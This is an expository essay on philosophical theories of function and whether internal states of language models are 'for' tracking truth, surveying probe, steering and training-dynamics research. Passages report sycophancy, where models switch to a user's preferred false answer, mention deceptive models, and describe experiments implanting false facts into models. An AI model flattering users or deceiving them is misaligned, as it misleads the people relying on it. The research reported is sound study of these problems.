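# Theories of function without selection history, applied to trained neural networks

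## What is a function, and when is it a function to track truth?

The function of a thing is what it is for, as opposed to what it merely happens to do. Kidneys, for example, are for filtering blood, and windshield wipers are for clearing water. Philosophers have argued in earnest since the 1970s over what makes such statements true. Their theories now bear on artificial neural networks, particularly large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside these models that differ between true and false statements. Whether those patterns are *for* tracking truth, or only happen to correlate with it, depends on what a function is. On the most widely held theory, a pattern's function depends on what evolution or training selected it for. Several rival theories do without that history, and they can give different answers about the same network.

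### The heart and its sound

The standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Hearts are for pumping, and the sound is a by-product, even though doctors can use it. *Function and Teleology*, by the philosopher of biology Justin Garson, sorts explanations of this difference into two families. On backward-looking explanations, pumping is the function because hearts exist today as a result of ancestral hearts pumping blood, whereas the noise did nothing to bring later hearts about. On forward-looking explanations, origins don't matter, and pumping is the function because it contributes to something important that the body does, such as staying alive, while the noise does not. In both families, being useful is not enough to make an effect a function. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) points out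 that noses hold up glasses, but nobody concludes that noses are for that.

A thing can also have a function and fail at it. In glomerulonephritis, a swelling of the kidney's filters, the kidney may stop filtering properly, and doctors call this a malfunction because filtering is still its function. A pebble doesn't filter blood either, but it isn't malfunctioning, because filtering was never its function. A thing can even have a function it never performs. Tugby's example in *Teleology* is a knife that is for cutting even though it never has occasion to cut anything. So a statement of function sets a standard that actual performance may or may not meet.

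Four accounts of where the standard comes from matter most here.

- On the selected-effects account, which philosophers also call the etiological account, a thing's function is the past effect that explains why selection kept or copied things of its kind.
- On the propensity account, a thing's function is an effect that now makes its bearer more likely to survive or persist in its normal surroundings.
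- On the goal-contribution account, a thing's function is its regular contribution to a goal of the system it belongs to, or of those who use it.
- On the organizational account, a thing's function is its contribution to maintaining a self-maintaining system that in turn maintains the thing.

All four accounts imply that the heart is for pumping. (It passes the organizational test because the heart muscle lives on the oxygen that the heart circulates.) 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) objects to the selected-effects account on the grounds that a heart's goal is presumably to pump the blood of the body it sits in, not the blood of dead ancestors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) brings Donald Davidson's Swampman into the discussion of machine learning. Swampman is physically identical to an evolved system but arose by accident, without that system's history.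 Its heart would pump as well as anyone's, but it has no function on the selected-effects account, while it can have one on the other accounts.

Robert Cummins proposed an even looser notion, in which a part's function is whatever it contributes to a capacity of the whole. Cummins was willing to give up the idea that a part can malfunction. On this view, a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood has lost the function. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say that a state inside a brain or a computer is mistaken.

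### Weights, states and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that depends on a large set of numbers called weights. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how it runs. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and also updates each list separately. From the last token's list in the final layer, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a very low one.

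A network state is a pattern of activity in these lists while the model processes a particular input. It comes and goes with the input, while the weights persist. Training changes only the weights, so it can preserve a tendency to enter a certain state on certain inputs, but not the state itself.

In pretraining, the model receives the opening of a passage, such as an encyclopedia article, and predicts the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The model succeeds by matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Fine-tuning comes later and uses chosen examples, ratings or checked results. With ratings, the model writes several answers to one question, people score them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Often a second model, trained to predict people's scores,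 does the scoring instead. With checked results, a program tests the answer, for instance by running code that the model wrote. Deployment is the period after training when people ask the model their own questions and its weights ordinarily stay fixed.

Apart from checked results, little in this process compares an answer directly with the facts. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the inference, made by some skeptics, that a language model knows nothing because it merely predicts sequences. They argue that the goal of training does not determine how a model reaches it. Evolution favored reproduction, they point out, yet humans track the truth in some domains some of the time. A model might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text or please raters. The four accounts are ways of answering the further question of whether anything inside such a model would have tracking truth as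 its *function*.

### What a truth-directed function is

A state has a truth-directed function when its function is to vary with whether something is the case, so it fails when it does not vary that way. Having such a function is easy to confuse with being accurate, producing true outputs, or carrying information.

A state can have the function of tracking truth even if it is wrong most of the time. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have a special alarm call for eagles. Suppose (Papineau does not vouch for the zoology) that the monkeys give the call on the slightest pretext, so that clouds and airplanes set off the vast majority of alarms. A false alarm wastes one glance upward, while missing an eagle may be fatal. The call's function is still to warn of eagles, because it brings a benefit only when an eagle is there. Similarly, the function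 of sperm is to fertilize eggs, even though nearly all sperm die without doing so.

High accuracy does little to show that a state has the function of tracking truth, since a state that followed expert opinion would nearly always be right and might have no function beyond following expert opinion. Success can also be luck. In another of Papineau's cases, a thirsty monkey walks toward a stream that, unknown to it, has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its water, but the belief about the stream has not performed its function.

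The truth of a model's outputs is a property of the text it writes, whereas the state in question is inside the model and precedes that text. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models answer questions in conversation, cites earlier evidence that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. A model playing a flat-earther could do this repeatedly. Conversely, a model that only copied a reliable encyclopedia would write truths without any internal state whose function was to distinguish true from false.

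A state can carry information without having the function of doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), one state carries information about another, roughly, when the second causes the first or the two reliably occur together. The thump of the heart carries information about the valves, which is why doctors listen to it, but informing doctors is not its function. On the stricter notion that Fred Dretske called indication, a state cannot indicate what is not so. Error is possible only when a state has the *function* of indicating something, because then it can fail to do so.

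Information in a network's state is decodable if an outside tool can read it, usually a probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to the model's states. The information is used if the model's later processing depends on it. Under teleosemantics, a family of theories, what a state represents depends on its function. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes two further requirements for representation under these theories, the right kind of selection history and the right kind of downstream use. Accounts without history drop the first requirement but still need some version of the second, since a state that affects nothing cannot contribute to survival, to a goal or to the upkeep of a system.

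### Why belief might need one

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* gives the example of someone who believes that snow is black and so has made a mistake, which someone who only imagines it has not. The difference is puzzling because the two attitudes have the same false content, and people act on pretenses and suppositions as well as on beliefs. Many philosophers infer that belief has a special tie to truth, which Bernard Williams summed up in 1973 with the slogan "belief aims at truth." Some take the aim to be an intention of the believer, and some take it to be a norm that governs belief. Others take it to be a function, so that the systems that form and revise beliefs are for getting them right, whether or not the believer ever thinks about it. This last reading is the easiest to apply to networks because it presupposes neither intentions nor a grasp of norms.

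Belief may be less closely tied to truth than the slogan "belief aims at truth" suggests. David Owens observes that guesses also aim at truth, so the aim alone cannot distinguish belief. Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Explaining doxastic transparency*, starts from the fact that when a person wonders whether to believe something, the question immediately becomes whether it is true. She explains this by a biological function of the mechanisms that produce human beliefs. But she holds that this is a contingent fact about believers with a certain biological history, and that what makes a state a belief is its role in motivation. Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, also thinks that role can distinguish belief from imagining, since beliefs determine whether and when a person acts on what they imagine.

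Interpretationists require less: they hold that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this into a test. They gave each model 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the culprit in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. From some of the replies they inferred a single number between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the other replies. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the replies correctly in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. This is good evidence that something stable and belief-like underlies the answers, but it leaves open what its function is, because a model that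 consistently tracked what its raters would think could be just as predictable.

### An invented example

In this invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. An internal state T drives its answers. When T is strong the model answers yes, when T is weak it answers no, and forcing T up or down changes the answer accordingly. Each question has a true answer, an answer that the human raters would approve, and an answer that is most common in the text the model learned from.

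Truth, raters and common text all agree on 900 questions. On 60, truth and raters agree, but common text differs. These might be popular myths such as "Humans use only 10 percent of their brains", one of the test statements in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), if text repeats the myth more often than it corrects it and the raters know better. On the remaining 40, raters and common text agree on a false answer, either because the raters share a widespread mistake or because they cannot check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where they cannot check. Developers train a model to answer weather questions from station reports that contain no measurement of sunshine. The developers cannot grade answers about sunshine against the fact, and the model may learn to give whatever answer people would judge to be true.

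T might be for marking truth, for marking rater opinion or for marking common text. If T did the job perfectly, the model's answers would earn these scores:

| What T is for | Scored by common text | Scored by raters | Scored by the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking truth | 900 | 960 | 1,000 |
| Marking rater opinion | 940 | 1,000 | 960 |
| Marking common text | 1,000 | 940 | 900 |

For example, a T that marks truth matches the raters on the 900 questions where everything agrees and on the 60 myths, but doesn't match them on the 40 questions where the raters are wrong.

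The model's answers do not settle which row is right. If they match the raters on all 1,000 questions, T may be for marking rater opinion and working perfectly, or it may be for marking truth and malfunctioning on 40 questions.

Real tests also have the large block of agreement. Researchers need settled, unambiguous questions to test a model on, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that on such questions truth coincides with many other properties, such as being both true and believed by most Westerners. The informative questions are therefore those on which truth and the other property differ, and a tenth of the total is not an unrealistic share. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether they agreed with each of many statements and whether most people would, and the two answers differed in about 10 percent of cases.

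In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built test sets entirely from split cases. In one set, the instructions ask for an answer in square brackets, but the correct sum is in round brackets and a wrong sum is in square ones, so the answer that follows the instructions is false. Other sets separate truth from what the model is likely to say, or from what a character it plays believes. Each of the eight existing probes they tested failed on at least one set. This is evidence about what the probes detect, but a state with a truth-directed function could still exist somewhere the probes do not read.

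The winning candidate in the table depends on the measure of success, and the theories of function differ over which measure counts. The selected-effects account uses the measure applied in training, which was fit to common text in pretraining, raters' approval where ratings drove the fine-tuning, and something closer to fit with the world where a program checked results. The propensity account uses whatever now makes the bearer of T more likely to last, which for a commercial model may have more to do with satisfied customers than with any of those three. On the goal-contribution account, the measure depends on whose goal counts, since a user who wants the facts and a company that wants high ratings would score the same answers differently. The organizational account first requires a self-maintaining system that T helps maintain and that maintains T in return.

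## What have experiments found that looks like truth-tracking inside language models?

Researchers use two steps to look for a state that marks truth. They first check whether they can tell from a model's activity if the statement it is processing is true or false. Then they alter that activity and see whether the model's answers change. The first step often succeeds for simple facts, but the second has given weaker results.

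### How a probe learns to read truth

Researchers train a probe on statements already labeled true or false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) used 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. The researchers fed each sentence to a model and recorded the model's internal state at the final token, where information from the whole sentence can collect. In their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this state is a list of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers.

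The probe is another list of 4,096 numbers, called w. Let h be the model's state and μ the average state over the training sentences. The probe multiplies each number in h − μ by the matching number in w and adds up the products to get a score, s. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability that the sentence is true. In an invented example with two numbers, if h − μ is (2, −1) and w is (1.5, 0.5), the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the probability is about 0.92. An algorithm adjusts w until the probabilities fit the known answers for 1,116 of the sentences, and the researchers test the probe on the other 478. Researchers call w a truth direction because moving the state along it raises the score.

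Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair backwards gets 0.

The first truth probes for language models date from 2022 and 2023. Azaria and Mitchell trained theirs on labeled statements. Burns and colleagues used no labels and instead searched for a pattern that gave consistent readings for a statement and its negation. Both methods proved fragile. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's method fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

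Poulis and colleagues found a likely reason. Their probes separated true from false city sentences almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes ranked negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards. A state that represented only whether the city and country belong together would produce this pattern, because a negated sentence is true when they don't. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

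The probes still transferred poorly to harder statements. A probe trained on sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored 0.57 on similar sentences with five cities. A probe trained on the five-city sentences scored 0.82, so the information was present in some form. The harder sentences were also longer, which may account for part of the drop. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the truth direction, making it nearly perpendicular to the original one.

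Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probed a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. Probes trained on one kind of truth scored above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four. This is better evidence of a general truth signal than success on statements about cities alone. However, one of the fictional truths is "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which describes an event that never happened. A probe that classifies this sentence as true may be detecting what the relevant texts support rather than what is true.

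The probes did much worse on sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions. They then repeated the questions with an invented biography in which the user claimed expertise and named a preferred answer, and collected the cases where the model switched to that answer. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55 at detecting these switches, barely better than guessing. This result matters because in sycophancy the answer the user approves of is not the true one. Fine-tuning seems to have contributed to the failure. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the version of the model that had only been pretrained, compared with 0.62 in the fine-tuned version.

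A probe trained on all the data sets at once did well on all of them, including the one on sycophancy. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside narrow ones. They acknowledge that the general direction may instead be a blend of several narrow signals. In that case, the researchers would have created the general signal by training the probe, and the model might not use it.

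### Information that the task never needs

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a model's states, but the model may not need that information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some of the networks, they kept only training pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to distinguish past from present tense using the networks' states.

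The probe detected tense about equally well whether or not tense was useful for the network's task. In one type of network, it was right 82.8 percent of the time when the network had been trained only on past-tense pairs, where tense couldn't help, and 82.9 percent when it had been trained on mixed pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent. Much of the information came from word vectors, lists of numbers for individual words that the researchers had taken from earlier training on other text. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63 percent but was still nearly the same in both cases.

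In a second experiment, networks had to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings, where it didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* far more often than chance. Networks with fewer units kept less of this irrelevant information, so today's much larger models probably have room for a lot of it. A language model could therefore contain a difference between true and false statements that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use.

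### Altering the state

The remedy is to change the state and watch the output. In the two-number example, subtracting twice w from (2, −1) gives (−1, −2). The score drops from 2.5 to −2.5, and the probe's probability drops from 0.92 to about 0.08. These changes follow from arithmetic, but whether the model's answer changes depends on what its later layers do with the state.

This kind of test has given clear results for grammar. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's states. The model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so it had been using that information.

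The evidence about truth is more mixed. Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked models whether statements were true or false, and shifted the models' internal states along a candidate truth direction while they answered. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes those directions as highly causal, but does not test whether models use the directions that its own probes found, which were consistent only in the more capable models. Also, when a model has to reply "True" or "False", a state that marks which word to say next would pass the same test as a state that marks the truth.

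Ying and colleagues avoided this problem by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,024 ordinary factual questions. They compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Pushing the state along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the ratio between the two probabilities by about 5 percent on average. Pushing it along the general direction lowered the ratio by about 7 percent. Both effects were small, and the model's confidence changed more than its choice of answer.

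So the direction that looks most like a general mark of truth has the least evidence that the model uses it to answer correctly. Ying and colleagues suggest that their test may partly explain this, because it used only factual questions, while the general direction also included information about sycophancy. But a state like T in the invented example, which drives every answer, would have had a much larger effect.

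### Facts implanted by further training

Another approach is to change what the model has learned and see how far the change spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, mostly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that took it for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages, then trained the target model on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

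The models then relied on most of these facts in tasks that never mentioned them. The altered model used the false temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Stating a false fact in the prompt had similar effects at first, but the model often stopped relying on it when a second model argued against it. Facts implanted by training mostly persisted through such debates. The exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to find what was wrong with a text.

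Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes they had trained on general knowledge. For most implanted facts, the probes classified the false version as true and the real fact as false. In a stricter test, they searched for any direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from genuine truths, and found one for most of the facts but not for the most plausible falsehoods. They warn that the model does not necessarily disbelieve a falsehood that can be separated this way, because the generated documents contained unusually many words for surprise, and the probe may have picked up on those.

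In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to accept whatever fact appeared in a special tag in its prompt. They counted how often it acted on a fact it had never seen in training, without citing the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. They also used a tool that translates the model's middle-layer states into the words those states make more likely. In the original model, the tool produced words like "false" and "incorrect" for false facts. In the trained model, it produced such words no more for false facts than for true ones.

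The researchers then rewarded the model directly for acting on the facts without mentioning the tag. This raised its score on some of their tests, but they caution that training on a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

These experiments are good evidence that models use what they have learned and don't just repeat it. They are weaker evidence that anything inside the models has the function of tracking truth. The implanted facts were chosen so that the training text contradicted the world, and the models' states mostly matched the text. As with T, this result has two possible explanations. The states may have the function of marking what the text supports, and be working properly, or they may have the function of marking truth, and be failing because their only source of information was wrong.

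### When a state counts as representing something

Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for when a state in a language model represents something. The state must carry information about that thing, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the thing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses criteria similar to the first two but drops the third, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

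Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like state, all of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** The state should usually be right about matters on which the model ought to be right.
- **Coherence:** Its readings should fit together, so that a high reading for "Paris is in France" goes with a low one for "Paris is not in France".
- **Uniformity:** The same way of reading the state should work across subjects.
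- **Use:** The model should rely on the state when it decides what to output.

They don't list misrepresentation separately, because any state that marks truth could mark a particular claim wrongly. By their standards, the states that probes have found do well on accuracy for simple facts, and on coherence after the middle layers have processed negation. The states fail on uniformity for counting and sycophancy, and there is little evidence that models use them.

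Use is also the hardest of the four to test. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity and the model switches to the newspaper, it was probably using that state. The test works because everyone knows what a good answer looks like. But accurate beliefs would help a truthful model and a deceptive one equally, they point out, and the two would produce very different outputs, so researchers need some idea of what a model is doing to recognize use.

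### Matching the world or matching the words

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, compares language models to maps. A map works because the relations among its marks mirror the relations among places, and states inside a model can mirror the world in the same way. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that simple probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines from the states of Llama-2 models. Because such matches are easy to find, Williams sets two tests that a match must pass to ground representation.

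The first test is causal sensitivity, which requires the model's later processing to respond to the relations in question. Differences in color among neurons would fail this test even if they happened to mirror something in the world, because nothing in the brain responds to them. Language models seem to respond to some relations among their states. Williams cites a study by Merullo and colleagues, who extracted the change in a model's state that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same change to the state for "China" pushed the model toward "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases, however.

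The second test, relevance to success, requires that the system do better at its tasks because the match is close. Distances among states in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to the distances among its own states, their match to the asteroids would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came close to testing both for geography. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the states of two models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. When a prompt mentioned a city such as Tokyo, they pushed the model's state toward or away from the position the probe associated with the city's real coordinates. Then they had the model complete sentences naming the city's country. Pushing the state away made the answers much worse, and pushing it closer made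 them slightly better.

Williams sees two shortcomings in this experiment. Chen and colleagues scored the answers against geographical facts, although training had rewarded both models only for predicting text. They also varied only how well the states matched the world, without comparing this to how well the states matched patterns in language.

Other work suggests that the second shortcoming is serious. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces the map-like arrangement of places in language models to the fact that how often two place names appear together in text depends mostly on the distance between the places. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) finds that in word vectors, which come from word use alone, the similarity between a place's name and words such as "madagascar" or "dengue" partly predicts the place's latitude, though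 such words state no coordinates. A state that matches word statistics will therefore match geography fairly well as a side effect.

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on the real pairs of countries and capitals or on word statistics. Researchers would look for cases where the two diverge, for example where "Australia" appears more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra. They would adjust the states in one layer to fit the real pairs more closely, and separately adjust them to fit the word statistics more closely. If the model relies on the real pairs, the first adjustment should improve its performance more than the second in at least one layer. The same design would work for a state that seems to mark truth. On questions where the facts differ from common text or raters' opinions, researchers could adjust the state to match the facts more closely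 and, separately, to match the text or the opinions more closely.

The result would still depend on what counts as better performance. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but the news hasn't spread, and a model still answers "Warsaw". Adjusting the model to say "Kraków" would improve its performance if its task is to name the capital, but worsen it if its task is to predict what people are likely to write.

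Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Use and usability* about a rat in a maze. Knowing the texture of the walls is useless to the rat while it looks for food, but useful if it wants to climb out. Experiments can establish that a state carries certain information and that changing the state raises or lowers a particular score, but not that this score is the one that matters, because the researchers chose it before they began. Williams would choose the score by looking at what training rewarded.

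## Does training select network states for tracking truth?

Williams uses past rewards to decide what counts as success, which is the central idea of the selected-effects account. On that account, a state like T has the function of tracking truth only if training is a form of selection and it selected T for tracking truth. Philosophers disagree about whether training meets either condition.

### The account in biology

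Larry Wright proposed an early version in 1973. He held that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump, and pumping results from having a heart. Christopher Boorse objected with the case of a scientist whose equipment has a leaking gas hose. The leak persists because the gas knocks the scientist out before he can mend the hose. The leak meets both of Wright's conditions, but nobody would say that its function is to knock out scientists.

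Ruth Millikan's 1984 version requires a history of copying, which excludes the leak because it isn't a copy of anything. A thing has what she calls a proper function when it descends by copying from earlier things that were copied partly because they had a certain effect. Karen Neander (1991) applied the idea to biology, defining a part's function as whatever such parts did in an organism's ancestors that led natural selection to favor them. A heart that can't pump is still for pumping, because its function depends on what ancestral hearts did.

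Selection can favor a thing for only some of its properties. Elliott Sober's example is a toy that sorts balls through smaller and smaller holes. If the smallest balls all happen to be green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. On the selected-effects account, only the property that caused the selection counts toward function. Truth and rater approval usually occur together, as size and color do in the toy, so applying the account to a network requires finding out which of them caused training to select the network's states.

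Copying is also a problem, because training preserves weights but not the passing states they produce. Millikan's treatment of the chameleon suggests a solution. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on. On a surface no chameleon has touched before, the skin takes on a pattern that has no ancestors. The pattern still has a function, which Millikan calls derived, because it comes from a mechanism whose function is to produce matching patterns. Similarly, a reading of T on a new question could derive its function from the tendency, stored in the weights, to produce such readings.

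### From evolution to learning

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) extends the account beyond evolution. As Williams explains, Shea describes three processes that can stabilize a disposition, meaning that they cause it to last or spread:

- **Natural selection.** Animals disposed to find food leave more offspring, so the disposition spreads through the population.
- **Contribution to persistence.** A single animal that finds food lives longer, and its disposition to find food lasts as long as it does.
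- **Learning from feedback.** An animal that gets food by behaving in a certain way becomes more likely to behave that way again.

An outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the disposition to produce it. A frog snaps at little black flying things, but this behavior stabilized because those things were usually nutritious. By this standard, a frog that swallows a black pellet has failed, even though it snapped at the sort of thing its eyes respond to. Neander disagreed, arguing that a toad's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, because that is what its visual system detects.

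For T to have a truth-directed function by this route, four things must be true. The weights must contain a stable tendency for T to be strong on some statements and weak on others. Training must have created or strengthened that tendency. Training must have done this because of T's effect on the model's answers. Finally, T's variation with the truth, rather than with something that usually accompanies the truth, must explain why T had the effect that training rewarded.

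### Whether gradient descent is selection

Some training procedures select among many systems, in the ordinary sense of selection. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), for example, describes a loop that runs many instances of a model, carries those whose actions earn rewards into the next round and drops the rest. Language models mostly learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a single network instead of choosing among several. The algorithm calculates for each weight whether a small increase would improve or worsen the model's score, then moves every weight slightly in the better direction.

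The case for calling this selection rests on treating the model's possible answers as the population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start from the probability that a model gives a certain answer to a certain prompt. Each training update multiplies that probability by some factor ω, which is above 1 for answers that become more likely. Each answer also has a trait score s, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the average trait score is then

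Δ(average s) = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. The first term, the covariance, is positive when answers with the trait gain probability. Suppose a model agrees with the user in 40 percent of its answers, and an update makes each of those answers 1.25 times as likely and every other answer about 0.83 times as likely. Agreement rises to 50 percent, and the covariance is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, the whole change. The second term covers changes in the score of the same answer. It is zero for agreement, since an answer that agrees with the user does so whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for an internal state, because training can change the model's representations. When Soubki and colleagues tracked internal traits, they kept this term at zero by training only the layers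 above the one they measured.

Other researchers have given similar descriptions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in each batch of reinforcement learning, a behavior gains weight in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its average advantage in reward. With equal advantages, a behavior in 20 percent of answers gains ten times as much weight as one in 2 percent, and a behavior that never occurs gains none. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Borgstede and Eggert (2021) had already extended the Price equation to reinforcement learning in a single animal, treating learning as selection among behaviors. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) gives a description closer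 to T, in which computations inside one network gain or lose influence over its actions.

But the equation alone can't show that training confers functions. Soubki and colleagues derive it from little more than the definitions of an average and a covariance, so it applies to almost any process that shifts probabilities. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses one formula to describe natural selection, gradient descent and Newton's method, a procedure for solving equations, but nobody thinks Newton's method gives functions to its successive guesses. A covariance also doesn't distinguish the property that caused the change from one that came along with it, like the color of the balls in Sober's example.

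A better reason to call reinforcement learning a form of selection is that the model generates several answers, and the update favors those that did better than the others. Garson's version of the selected-effects account fits this fairly well. It allows things to acquire functions without being copied, if some members of a population outlast others because of what they do, as when a developing brain keeps some synapses and loses others. Answers to the same prompt do compete, because their probabilities must add up to 1.

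Pretraining fits less well, because the algorithm makes the actual next token more probable whether or not the model would ever have produced it. This is learning from feedback, so it can stabilize dispositions in Shea's sense, but it is not selection in Neander's sense. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) consider it unclear whether models undergo the relevant kind of selection, but hold that learning may be enough. The more serious disagreement is about what the learning favors.

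### What pretraining favors

Williams argues that pretraining stabilizes a disposition to produce probable text. The training algorithm isn't sensitive to whether text is true, so it doesn't weaken the disposition to write a falsehood when that is the likeliest continuation. In his example, Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but a model still answers "Warsaw". If the model has only been pretrained and most people still write "Warsaw", he counts the answer as a success, because it is the kind of outcome that training reinforced.

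It doesn't follow that every state inside the model is for matching text. A part's function often serves a further end. Natural selection favors hearts because they help animals survive and reproduce, and hearts do this by pumping blood. A state might likewise help a model predict text by tracking facts. Williams describes a model that has to continue a passage by someone who knows little geography. The model might first represent the real capital and then change its answer to the mistake that such a person would make.

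Tracking truth could help a network predict text. Suppose a myth comes up in 100 passages, 70 by casual writers who repeat it and 30 from reference works that correct it. A state that marks only the most common answer predicts 70 passages correctly, while a state that marks the truth, combined with one that marks the type of writer, predicts all 100. Training could then favor the truth-marking state because it marks truth, even though the final score depends only on text. But a state that marks what reference works say would do just as well, so no score on these passages could distinguish the two.

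The best evidence for such states comes from games. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss Othello-GPT, a model trained only on written sequences of moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board, which helped it predict legal moves. They distinguish the model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from an ultimate function of predicting legal moves. In a 2026 restatement, they still present this part of their argument as tentative and most plausible for formally constrained domains. The restriction matters because the moves of a game determine the position on the board, whereas ordinary text about the world contains mistakes, fiction and lies.

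Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that models can acquire functions from a prompt. If a prompt pairs some color names with numerical color codes, the model can learn to produce codes for other colors, and its answers are right or wrong depending on the colors themselves. They count this as learning because its effects resemble those of gradient descent. But it is a weak basis for a selected effect, because the weights don't change, the model gets no feedback on its own attempts, and what it learned disappears when the conversation ends.

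### What tuning favors

The case for truth-directed functions is stronger when people rate answers for accuracy. Williams argues that this kind of fine-tuning works against false answers *because* they are false, so correctness helps cause the model's later dispositions. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that the model acquires the function of producing factually correct statements, since developers instruct raters to rank answers by norms that include truthfulness. A model that later writes a falsehood has therefore failed to perform that function. Their 2026 restatement applies the argument directly to internal states, which persist through fine-tuning when the information they carry helps the model give true answers.

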